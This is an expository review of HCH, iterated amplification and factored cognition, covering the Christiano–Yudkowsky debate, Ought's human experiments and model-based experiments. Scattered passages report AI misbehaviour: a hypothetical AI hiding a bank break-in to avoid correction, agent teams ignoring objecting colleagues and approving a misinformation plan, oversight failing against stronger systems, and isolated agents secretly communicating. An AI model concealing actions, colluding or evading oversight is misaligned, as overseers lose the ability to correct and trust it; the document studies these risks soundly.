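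For Christiano's induction to work, workers must be able to recognise dangerous ways of splitting a question, and there must be enough safe ways for the group to keep improving. Christiano thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky about amplification was really about whether intellectual work can be divided. If he was right, the group's safety depends on factored cognition as much as its capability does.

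Yudkowsky also doubted that a safe group would produce a safe trained model. He expected a trained network to do mostly what its training data indicated, with strange exceptions that he called "weird squiggles". A model with such exceptions would then help produce the next model. He also argued that if people could check each step of reasoning and be sure that the steps added up to an aligned and intelligent whole, they would already know enough to build an aligned system directly.

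This last argument seems too strong. Someone can check every line of a proof without being able to find the proof. However, mathematicians have agreed on rules for what counts as a valid line, and nobody has such rules for safe reasoning. Christiano hoped that alignment might resemble cryptography, in which programmers can write a library once and then use longer keys as computers get faster. He gave this more than a one-in-three chance and thought Yudkowsky gave it less than one in ten.

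### Workers who see only a few words

Even a well-meaning worker can read something that changes its behaviour, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, and its answers might then corrupt other workers. If one message in a million could do this, a tree of a billion workers who each read one message would contain about a thousand such cases.

Short shifts offer some protection, because a person can read only a little in ten minutes. In one discussion, a participant suggested that almost no naturally occurring page of text would corrupt someone's values within an hour. Another replied that an AI system might be able to write a page that would, using only a model of the reader and fairly crude optimisation. The first suggestion also would not cover messages inside a large group of models, because those would not be naturally occurring text.

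In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano intended the limit on message size to protect the whole group as well as each worker. If the group breaks up every input complex enough to contain an attack on one worker, the simplest successful attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack, until no message of feasible complexity could succeed. He still needed to show, among other things, that the group would behave well if all its members did. Keeping messages small protects the members but leaves open Yudkowsky's question about the group as a whole.

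Readers came to call Christiano's "impoverished overseer" a low-bandwidth overseer. He speculated that such a worker would probably be safe if it could receive only 10⁸ different inputs, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these figures correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words. People could check the response to every input in the smaller set. At a minute each, this would take about 830 working years, which a large project could manage, but 10³⁰ responses would be far too many to check.

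To see what workers can do with so little information, Christiano tried a game in which two players argue about what is in a picture the judge can't see. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, that player says two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and the argument continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily, and he took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images.

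But people don't recognise cats in this way. One reader of Christiano's posts concluded that a system of low-bandwidth workers would learn explicit methods of reasoning that people had first worked out, instead of learning to reason by imitating people. That would remove much of the appeal of imitating a person, who brings common sense and familiar motives to a task. In a later discussion, another participant thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive with other AI systems.

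### Whether small pieces leave room for corrigibility

Wei Dai asked whether a model could learn corrigibility safely from such small pieces. Roughly, a corrigible system tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. He suggested that people's sense of how to be corrigible might resemble the translator's skill, which works only on whole passages. When he considered how he would try to be corrigible himself, he found that he would build a picture of the user, use it to interpret the request, and weigh the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. He couldn't fully explain how he did any of this. A worker who sees only a few words can't do it, and may take an ambiguous request literally without noticing the ambiguity.

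The group might learn these skills from outside sources, as Christiano had suggested for translation. Wei Dai doubted that this would help. He did not see why amplification would be better than ordinary machine learning if the workers contributed only literal-minded steps. Consulting outside experts would also bring back the original problem, because a long exchange could manipulate the expert and a short one would leave out most of what the expert knows. He could see no safe way for a system to learn corrigibility.

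Christiano's answer depended on separating corrigibility from competence. Wei Dai had imagined an AI system that, when asked to make money, secretly breaks into a bank because it doesn't realise its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought a system could more plausibly avoid deliberate evasion than avoid every mistake. A system that never evades correction might start with a poor understanding of people and improve as they correct it and as amplification makes it more capable.

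Wei Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood the term. Christiano called the objection a reasonable response to what he had published, but not a decisive one against his current ideas. He also admitted that he had no precise definition of corrigibility. His distinction reduces what each worker has to know, but correction is of little use after an irreversible mistake. Another reader argued that a system must at least recognise which decisions are serious enough to check with the user, and thought this would take much of the same understanding of people. Christiano disagreed, and said that failing to recognise an important decision was not in itself incorrigible.

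### Bureaucracies and the labour of checking

Wentworth's comparison of HCH with a bureaucracy raises a related doubt about whether anyone in a large group would notice if the group went wrong. He based the comparison partly on his own experience of organisations trying to grow. In his view, they struggle because good ways of dividing a new problem are scarce, and because it is hard to judge who has done good work without knowing the subject. Government intelligence services resemble HCH because they exist to help someone at the top make decisions, but as far as he knew they were no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies. He also pointed out that software engineers often solve the wrong problem even after hearing a full explanation of the right one.

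A supporter of HCH replied that these difficulties make it inefficient, but that this matters little because HCH is imaginary and has unlimited labour. It could spend more than 99 per cent of that labour on checking. The person at the top could pass a question on unchanged to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches, criticise one another and fail more often than they succeed. Workers could keep asking whether they had misunderstood the question. The supporter was less confident about iterated amplification, because a real training scheme can't support such elaborate structures.

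Wentworth answered that some checking can't be delegated. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell which advisers can, and hiring another adviser to choose among them leaves the same problem. The supporter expected a carefully chosen team, with a couple of weeks and their own HCH to consult, to find most of the precautions they needed. Wentworth objected that if HCH fails to ask an important question, the team won't notice by watching it unless they already know the question.

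More labour helps when reviewers miss different things. If ten reviewers each independently overlook a flaw one time in ten, all ten will overlook it once in ten billion times. But the workers in HCH are copies of one person. If that person lacks the knowledge to see the flaw, every copy will miss it, however many there are. The limit is then the worker's ability, or perhaps the time the worker has had to study the subject.

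Checking also becomes harder when the system under review is much more capable than the first overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives numerical examples of nested oversight, which uses several levels of overseers. In these examples, oversight succeeds less than 52 per cent of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and less often against stronger systems. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. These figures describe a contest, so they don't apply directly to HCH workers who all want to help. They matter if amplification or distillation has already produced a system that works against its overseers.

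Wentworth noted that his argument about missing questions also applies to human thought, since people can't see their own blind spots. A faithful simulation of people reflecting for a long time would do at least as well as those people would have done. HCH departs from this, so its defenders have to show that it doesn't miss more as a result. Armstrong's doubts about long simulations suggest that a faithful one would be difficult to build.

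### Teams of language models

Developers now run teams of language models, so researchers can test part of this dispute. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to single models and to teams of copies of the same model, each in a different role. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals in situations based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, and two involved writing software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved more of the business goals but followed Anthropic's published ethical principles for its models less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics, compared with 0.72 for those of single models. Single models also refused more often, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the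 gap in the main automated scores.

The transcripts resemble what Yudkowsky feared. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them. In a news recommendation task, most single models added fixed safeguards against misinformation, but the teams almost never did. Reviewers didn't reliably help either. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation even though it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

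With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.483 to 0.045 for the business proposals, and from 0.154 to 0.007 for software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It stayed at 0.142 for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with the OpenAI models they tried. Dividing a task among agents therefore doesn't always make the result worse, and better workers can sometimes make up for the loss of context.

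Unlike HCH workers, the agents in these teams could exchange messages throughout a task and had business goals. An HCH worker could also repeat the ethical constraints in every sub-question. But each recipient would then spend part of a short shift reading them, and the worker writing the question would have to know in advance which constraints might matter.

### Whether the workers are really separate

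People who argue about whether HCH is safe usually assume that workers communicate only through the questions and answers in the tree. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. Designing model runs to be separate therefore doesn't guarantee that they are. In any scheme that treats several reviewers as independent, reviewers who can communicate might agree on what to overlook.

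METR's finding doesn't show that HCH would fail in the same way. HCH is a definition, and its imaginary workers have no way to communicate beyond the permitted channels unless someone adds one. The agents were also not imitating a person who answers one small question and then stops. We also can't tell from the incident whether workers who used only the permitted channels would be safe as a group, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about.

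## Experiments and records of people who worked in short turns or large groups

Yudkowsky and Christiano had little data about people who work the way HCH's workers do. Ought began to collect some in autumn 2018, when it asked programmers to solve puzzles in ten-minute turns. It also tried splitting questions into trees of subquestions. Paid online crowds and ordinary software teams also divide large tasks among many people, but their members usually know what the task is and remember it the next day.

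### Ten minutes at a programming puzzle

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris turned Christiano's proposal into this game. The first player receives a hard problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will see. New players take over in turn until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris imagined that players would keep a list of tasks at the top of the email, such as investigating three approaches in turn, comparing the summaries, and pursuing the best approach.

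He guessed that building a website's interface would take less than twice as long this way. He thought that no number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools. He also wondered how the slowdown would depend on the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed hopeless to him, and two-week turns seemed quite a bit easier than ten-minute ones.

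Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. Each new player saw the original problem, whereas an HCH worker deep in the tree would not. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle and expected the relay to be substantially slower.

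In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Some chains show how differently the attempts went:

| Puzzle | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, probably because of one bug |

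The relays solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but a shortage of total labour could explain most of the failures. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each, which is within the range that one person would have needed. Fifteen puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, and so got at most 50 minutes. If a relay loses half its time to reading and writing notes, 72 minutes of labour leaves 36 for the puzzle, which isn't enough for many of them.

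Pandigital Step Numbers is harder to explain that way. Its 41 players spent a total of 410 minutes on it, more than four times Ought's longest estimate for someone working alone.

Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler problems than one person. It had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and it thought players might improve as they learned to divide problems and coordinate. The volunteers' skill also varied widely, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone, so chains may have stalled because players lacked the skill. Every turn lasted ten minutes, so the experiment did not answer Shlegeris's question about longer and shorter turns.

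### Notes, bugs and clear next steps

In the Pandigital Step Numbers puzzle, players had to count the whole numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept a record of which digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The problem was large and complex, and nobody found the faulty line in ten minutes. The mistake was still there when the last player finished.

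A small test might have exposed the bug. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program that overlooks the leading 9 would find none. A player could work out the right answer on paper without reading the code, then run the program on ten-digit numbers and compare. Ought thought three tactics had helped: writing tests for parts of a problem, spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player, and keeping a list that separated tasks ready to start from those that still needed to be made concrete.

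One player later described how much these notes mattered. Some puzzles came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases the player spent the whole ten minutes reading and didn't even have time to restate the problem. Under the orientation-cost model, such a turn adds nothing. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

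The same player compared the relay to returning to their own project after a break. Poor notes also slow down a person who has forgotten what they tried. One long-lived worker therefore also has to spend time working out where things stand, but only after interruptions, whereas in a relay this happens every ten minutes.

In at least one document, players agreed to devote some turns entirely to organising information. A reader of the results suggested making this a rule for every Nth player, because someone who tries to code first and tidies up only after getting stuck has already used most of the turn. Ought reported that players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much direct progress as possible and concentrated on leaving the puzzle in a better state for the next person.

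Players could learn this because they remembered their earlier turns. An HCH worker has no such memory, but the person the workers copy could practise beforehand, so that every copy starts with the skill. Inexperience is therefore a weakness of this experiment more than of HCH. The ten-page document is a more serious problem for HCH, because every copy would have to read it.

### Reading questions split into a tree

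While the relay ran, Ought also had people work in question trees like those in its 2018 talk, using a web application called Mosaic. The software assigned the work because a human manager had found doing so unexpectedly difficult.

Over two months, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each task. A worker reading 250 words a minute could read only 375 words in that time, so could not finish a long passage.

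Questions that one person can answer in five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long, and the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. If those hours were elapsed time, with seven or more people working at once, the difference in labour was larger still. Ought was still confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and said that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

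The overhead was much smaller where someone already knew the method. Derek Elkins, a research engineer at Ought, built a question-answering system that turned people's earlier answers into reusable rules. He worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the system could then evaluate any other expression without a person's help. The language can express any computation, so this is a practical version of the universality result for clerks. The SAT questions had no such procedure, so participants had to work out how to split each one while being timed.

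Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and might make the problem harder than it needed to be. It became more hopeful about giving workers more time and limiting how much each could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This made sense for studying factored cognition, but it made the later experiments less informative about working time, because a worker with half an hour and 400 characters may lack context but still have enough time.

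Ought also introduced "oracles", people who knew the full background and could answer any sub-question directly. They took over the branches that Ought was already confident people could split up, and the ordinary participants worked on the doubtful ones. With oracles, a small group can test the difficult part of a tree that is too large for the group to finish, but somebody has to decide in advance which branches are easy.

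### Judges who cannot read the whole text

In March 2019, Ought switched from having groups produce answers to having them judge answers produced by others. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding the answer from small pieces. And a model that cannot imitate people exactly needs a measure of which of its answers are better, which judges can supply.

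In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a false but plausible one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything more. The experts could mislead the judges but not misquote the review.

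Ought had hoped that playing the game would be enough for participants to discover good ways to question the experts. Participants found some useful tactics, but many worked only for this game and for music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategy for long periods, and that a background in probability and logic helped. This is awkward for a scheme in which nobody works for long, although these strategists could in principle devise a strategy first and teach it to the person whom the workers copy.

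The trees also grew very large. After more than two months, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions in one tree, and it was still unfinished. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore only one path and to accept each other's answers elsewhere in the tree, much as the debaters do in the halving protocol of Irving and colleagues. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week, but Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

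Ought (2020) followed with a simpler experiment, using film reviews by the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

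With no evidence to look at, the judges did no better than chance. They did better with quotations, and perhaps slightly better again when the argument had a middle layer of smaller claims:

| What the judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Quotations for the claim | 82% | 36% | 65% |
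| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures look better than they should because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and used the most favourable rule for each row. The first row gives an idea of how much this helps, since judges with no information reached 55 per cent, when rejecting every claim would have scored about 51. Under three other settings for the deepest arguments, accuracy was 67, 59 and 55 per cent.

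The last two rows differ by only about two claims in 49, and some judges in the deeper version could read more text. Ought said it could not tell whether the extra layer had helped. The same Ought employees also wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and they looked for claims that suited arguments of this size.

Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and longer arguments give them more chances to wrongly reject a true claim. The deeper arguments had about four steps on average. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, they will accept a true claim with four steps about two thirds of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments five layers deep, which would have 121 steps if each claim had three smaller claims under it. Even judges who correctly accepted 99 per cent of sound steps would then accept only 30 per cent of true claims. Following one disputed path avoids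 this problem because the path has only five steps, but the experts then have to choose the right path.

Some mistakes came from the small amount of text that each judge could see. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature people in their twenties, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a paragraph described a woman's run of bad days with obvious sympathy. As a whole it was positive about the film, although no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

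These cases resemble Wei Dai's translator, who needs whole passages to use his skill. They also suggest a remedy, because a worker who knew that the characters' ages were in dispute could ask others to search the review for evidence of their ages. The rebutting expert could only quote, not explain. Ought expected explanations and larger trees to help but had not tested either, so it remained unclear how many errors came from working with small pieces in general and how many from this particular format.

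### Why Ought moved on

The relay solved a few puzzles and the judges did somewhat better than chance, so Wentworth's later verdict that Ought's attempt did not work at all is too harsh. But the supporters of factored cognition got much less than they had hoped, and no group did anything that one competent person could not have done faster.

Ought finished its experiments on judging arguments at the end of 2019. Evans (2020) announced the last results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, who didn't find the results very conclusive, asked in a comment what had happened to the planned follow-ups and what this implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Ought went on to build Elicit, a tool that first helped people make forecasts and later helped them search scientific papers.

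Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) lists factored cognition among approaches that were still unproven, but does not attribute the change to the results. It says that human work is too expensive for reasoning on the scale Ought wanted. At 150 hours of work a week, a tree of a billion ten-minute workers would take about 21,000 years. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder, later presented Elicit as a continuation of the same research, with language models doing the small tasks that people had done.

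### Crowds that follow a plan

Companies and researchers had been splitting work among strangers for years before Ought began. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, people typically label an image or check a search result and then move on. *CrowdForge* (Kittur, Smus and colleagues, 2011) used the same kind of workers to write encyclopaedia articles. One worker wrote an outline, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the articles about New York City slightly above those that workers had written alone, and about level with the Simple English Wikipedia article.

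The task was well suited to being split among many workers. A worker collecting facts about the city's museums did not need to know what another had found about its climate, just as the clones in Cotra's house-buying example could check prices and schools separately. The workers also already knew what an encyclopaedia article looks like. The researchers had designed the sequence of steps in advance, so the crowd did not have to work out how to divide the task.

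In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) followed 22 workers in six online teams that were developing websites, where design decisions affect the code and vice versa. A fixed sequence of tasks helped the workers coordinate, but it often stopped them from adapting when they learned something unexpected. Retelny and colleagues suggested that any system that fixes the sequence beforehand might be unable to handle complex work.

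In HCH, each worker decides what to ask after reading the replies so far, so it is not such a system, but it has a milder form of the same difficulty. A worker who discovers that the whole plan is wrong can't change it and can only say so in an answer. Somebody higher up then has to understand the objection, within one shift, well enough to throw away work already done. The website teams had only 22 people in total, and they could at least talk to one another.

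### What newcomers can pick up from others

Some knowledge survives a complete change of workers without anyone writing it down. In *Crowd Memory* (Lasecki, White and colleagues, 2012), a crowd jointly steered a character through a video game maze for an hour. Each room had two buttons, and both opened the next door. The first workers were told to press a particular one, while people who joined later could only watch what the group did. The crowd pressed the same button as before more than 95 per cent of the time, even though its membership had turned over completely several times.

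The rule in this case was a choice between two buttons, so newcomers could learn it by watching a single door. They also overlapped with people who already knew the rule, whereas workers in HCH never overlap. Near the end, the number of connected workers briefly fell to zero, and the next group pressed the wrong button.

Lasecki and colleagues also tested whether individual workers remember small jobs. Designers of crowd systems often assume they do not. In each of three rounds, workers looked for gold behind one of nine doors, and it was always the same door. They opened a median of 12 doors on their first attempt and three, the minimum, when they returned to the job. People who came back six hours later had forgotten almost nothing. Anyone who uses a real crowd as a model of HCH therefore has to prevent workers from recognising a task they have seen before. Ought tried to do this with its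 film reviews by asking judges whether they already knew the context and discarding their answers if they did.

A chain of people can also improve a tool that none of them understands. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to place the weights so that it rolled down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. After five people, the wheels were considerably faster, but the fifth person understood what made a wheel fast no better than the first.

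In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not make the wheels improve any faster. Two things matter, the weights' distance from the axle and their balance around it, and most theories covered only one. People who inherited a theory about one tended to explore it and neglect the other, so a clear explanation could leave them with a narrower view than they would have had without it.

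This result is mildly encouraging for the idea that short-lived workers could improve how neural networks are trained without learning calculus. But everyone who worked on the wheel got a reliable score within minutes, which wouldn't happen in a long research programme. It is less encouraging for safety, because a group that improves a design this way may be unable to explain why the design works or foresee when it will fail.

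### Years of training and the cost of adding people

Science spreads knowledge over many people with limited lives. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can contribute. He found that in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, the age at which people first obtained a patent rose by about 0.6 years each decade, and the average team grew by about 17 per cent. Inventors also became more specialised.

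In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found a similar trend among Nobel laureates and famous inventors. Those at the end of the twentieth century were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at the beginning, and they did not make up for the delay by being more productive later in life.

Both sides of the argument over HCH can use these figures. Larger and more specialised teams support Christiano's view that people can divide up knowledge that none of them could hold alone. But the specialists still trained for longer than their predecessors, which suggests that people found no way to divide the subject into parts that somebody could learn quickly. People may also start later for other reasons, such as longer degrees. We can't tell from these records whether people could divide the subject that way if they had to, because universities and employers have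 had little reason to look for a version of physics that a newcomer can use within ten minutes.

HCH also has the advantage that each short-lived worker starts with the education of the person it copies, which may include twenty years of studying physics. That education counts here as ability, and acquiring it takes none of the worker's ten minutes. The burden of knowledge affects HCH only when a task needs subjects that the person never studied, or ideas that the tree itself has produced. A task that nobody can yet do seems likely to need both, and each copy then has to learn the new material from the beginning.

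Software managers know a related problem as Brooks's law. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". His example was a team of three that falls behind schedule and adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, the training takes three person-months, one for the trainer and one for each newcomer, before the newcomers contribute anything.

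Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and it comes from a manager's experience rather than an experiment. It concerns projects with a deadline that add people after the work has started. HCH has no deadline, so it can tolerate delay as long as the added workers eventually contribute something.

Brooks also counted communication as added work. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 1,225 for fifty. In a tree of fifty workers, each deals only with the one above and those below, so there are only 49 links. Because HCH has this structure, it avoids much of the coordination Brooks described, but two branches may never learn that they need each other's results.

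Dividing work among short-lived workers does not avoid the need for training. Members of a real team remember what they learn about a project and know its purpose, so they can answer a colleague's question without first reading the history of the work. A programmer who needs a month to learn the system and then stays for two years spends about 4 per cent of that time on training. If each programmer had to leave after one day, and the notes they left could not shorten the month, each would start no further along than the last.

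## Experiments with models that solve tasks in small pieces

Language models suit this kind of experiment better than volunteers in some ways. A developer can start thousands of runs of one model, all with the same knowledge and no record of earlier runs unless someone provides notes. Each run is therefore close to a worker in HCH. Since 2018, researchers have used such runs to trace paths through graphs, summarise novels and solve puzzles.

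In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how to split the task and the models only solved the pieces. The experiments therefore test whether short-lived workers can follow a method, but not whether they can find one, which was Yudkowsky's question about Hessian-free optimisation.

### The first models trained by amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) put iterated amplification into practice. They call the expert H and the model in training X. H receives a question, asks X a sub-question, reads the reply, and then asks another. After a fixed number of replies, H writes an answer, and X learns to produce that answer directly.

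An expert could not do this for every training question, so a second model, the "human predictor" H′, learns to imitate H. Four processes run at once. H answers a few questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question and answer. H′ learns from these records to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the replies. H′ also takes H's place to answer many more questions with X's help. X learns from those answers.

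At the start X replies at random, so it can learn something useful only from questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those, it can give H sensible replies to simple sub-questions. H can then answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. H′ has to keep learning too, because the replies it reads change as X improves.

Each of the five tasks involved a structure too large for H to see at once. In one, X had to find the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. In another, X had to find the value of a variable whose definition referred to other variables, which referred to others in turn. H could look up single facts, such as whether a link joined two points.

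In these experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human H with a short program they had written, which specified how to split each task.

### Halving a permutation

The simplest task splits a long run in half, as the tree did with the 1,024 updates. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 is a table that sends each number to a number, with no two going to the same place. The question is where you end up if you start at x and follow the table k times, for k up to 63. H splits the question with two rules:

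σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose H has to follow the table 45 times from 7. It asks X where 22 steps from 7 lead. If X replies 31, H asks where 22 steps from 31 lead. If X replies 12, H looks up 12 in the table to take the forty-fifth step. To answer a question about 22 steps, H asks two questions about 11 steps. For 11 steps, it asks two questions about 5 steps and does one lookup, and for 5 steps, it asks two questions about 2 steps and does one lookup. H can take two steps without help.

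X therefore learns in stages. First it learns to take two or three steps at once, which H can demonstrate alone. With X's help, H can then answer questions about four to seven steps, then eight to 15, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63. By the end, X can answer a question in one go that would take H up to 63 lookups, although nobody showed H or X a correct answer to a long question.

Mistakes also pass up through the stages. H needs two correct replies, each covering 22 steps, to get 45 steps right, so the amplified group was slightly less accurate at each stage than X had been at the stage before. X was always a little less accurate than the group it imitated.

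Christiano and colleagues compared X, which was trained by amplification, with a model trained directly on correct answers. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly, although each question took about twice as much computation. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while X needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

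That is encouraging for a scheme that depends on short samples of human work. At ten minutes each, 24,000 samples would take one person two years. But Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more samples, and they said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split such tasks at all.

The permutation task is also unusually easy to distil. A network that sees the whole table can combine it with itself to get the table for two steps, computing all 64 entries in parallel. Five such doublings give the table for 32 steps. The row of 200 cells has far too many possible states for a table like this, so X's success is weak evidence about processes without a shortcut.

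### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used real books and real people. Their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could read only about 1,500 words at a time, while the novels they trained it on averaged more than 100,000. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each worker also saw as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

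People trained the model by writing summaries for it to imitate and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they didn't need to read the whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that joined them worked about as well as training on the whole tree of summaries, because the skill of summarising a few passages carried over to the rest.

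For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote summaries and rated the model's. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and over 15 per cent scored five. On average, the model's summaries still scored well below those people wrote. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries of any single piece, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

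Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because it hadn't seen the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear. Wu and colleagues also worried about mysteries, in which an early detail turns out to matter much later, and about love or resentment that builds slowly. Each sign of the feeling may be too small to include in a chapter summary, even though the feeling is a main theme of the book. If each round of summarizing keeps one detail in ten, only one in a thousand is left after three rounds.

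As with Ought's film reviews, a worker who knew which detail mattered could have had others search for it, but the workers in this experiment could not ask questions. The researchers' program decided how to split the text before anyone read it. Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of splitting might help with some of the problems. It might not help with the slow build-up of resentment, because nobody would know to ask about it.

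### Arithmetic with the steps written out

EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available language models, tested factored cognition on GPT-3 with sums such as this one:

(9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 = (9 + −2 × 7) × 6 = (9 + −14) × 6 = −5 × 6 = −30

GPT-3 was given ten worked examples, each with one operation per step, and then wrote out its own steps for a new expression. For comparison, it answered directly after ten examples that gave only the results. The depth of an expression is the number of operations that must be done one after another.

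| Depth | Correct with steps | Correct without steps | Steps that were wrong | Malformed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 33.78% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 59.28% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 79.61% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth. Giving GPT-3 the same amount of blank space to fill before answering did not help, so the gain came from what it wrote, not just from the extra computation.

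Longer expressions would lower the scores even if every step stayed equally reliable, but the error rate per step also rose, from about one in three to four in five. EleutherAI attributed this to each step becoming too complex for the model. In a deeper expression, GPT-3 had to copy more brackets correctly every time it did a sum, and many of the malformed responses had unbalanced brackets. This is like giving each human worker a larger piece of the task without any increase in ability.

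In a second test, one run of GPT-3 listed the values it needed to evaluate a function, other runs found those values, and another run combined them. This method was right 22 per cent of the time at depth 1, 5.7 per cent at depth 2 and 0.9 per cent at depth 3. Direct answers were right 2.8, 0.6 and 0 per cent of the time. The prompt may partly explain the low accuracy, because one of its published examples gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44.

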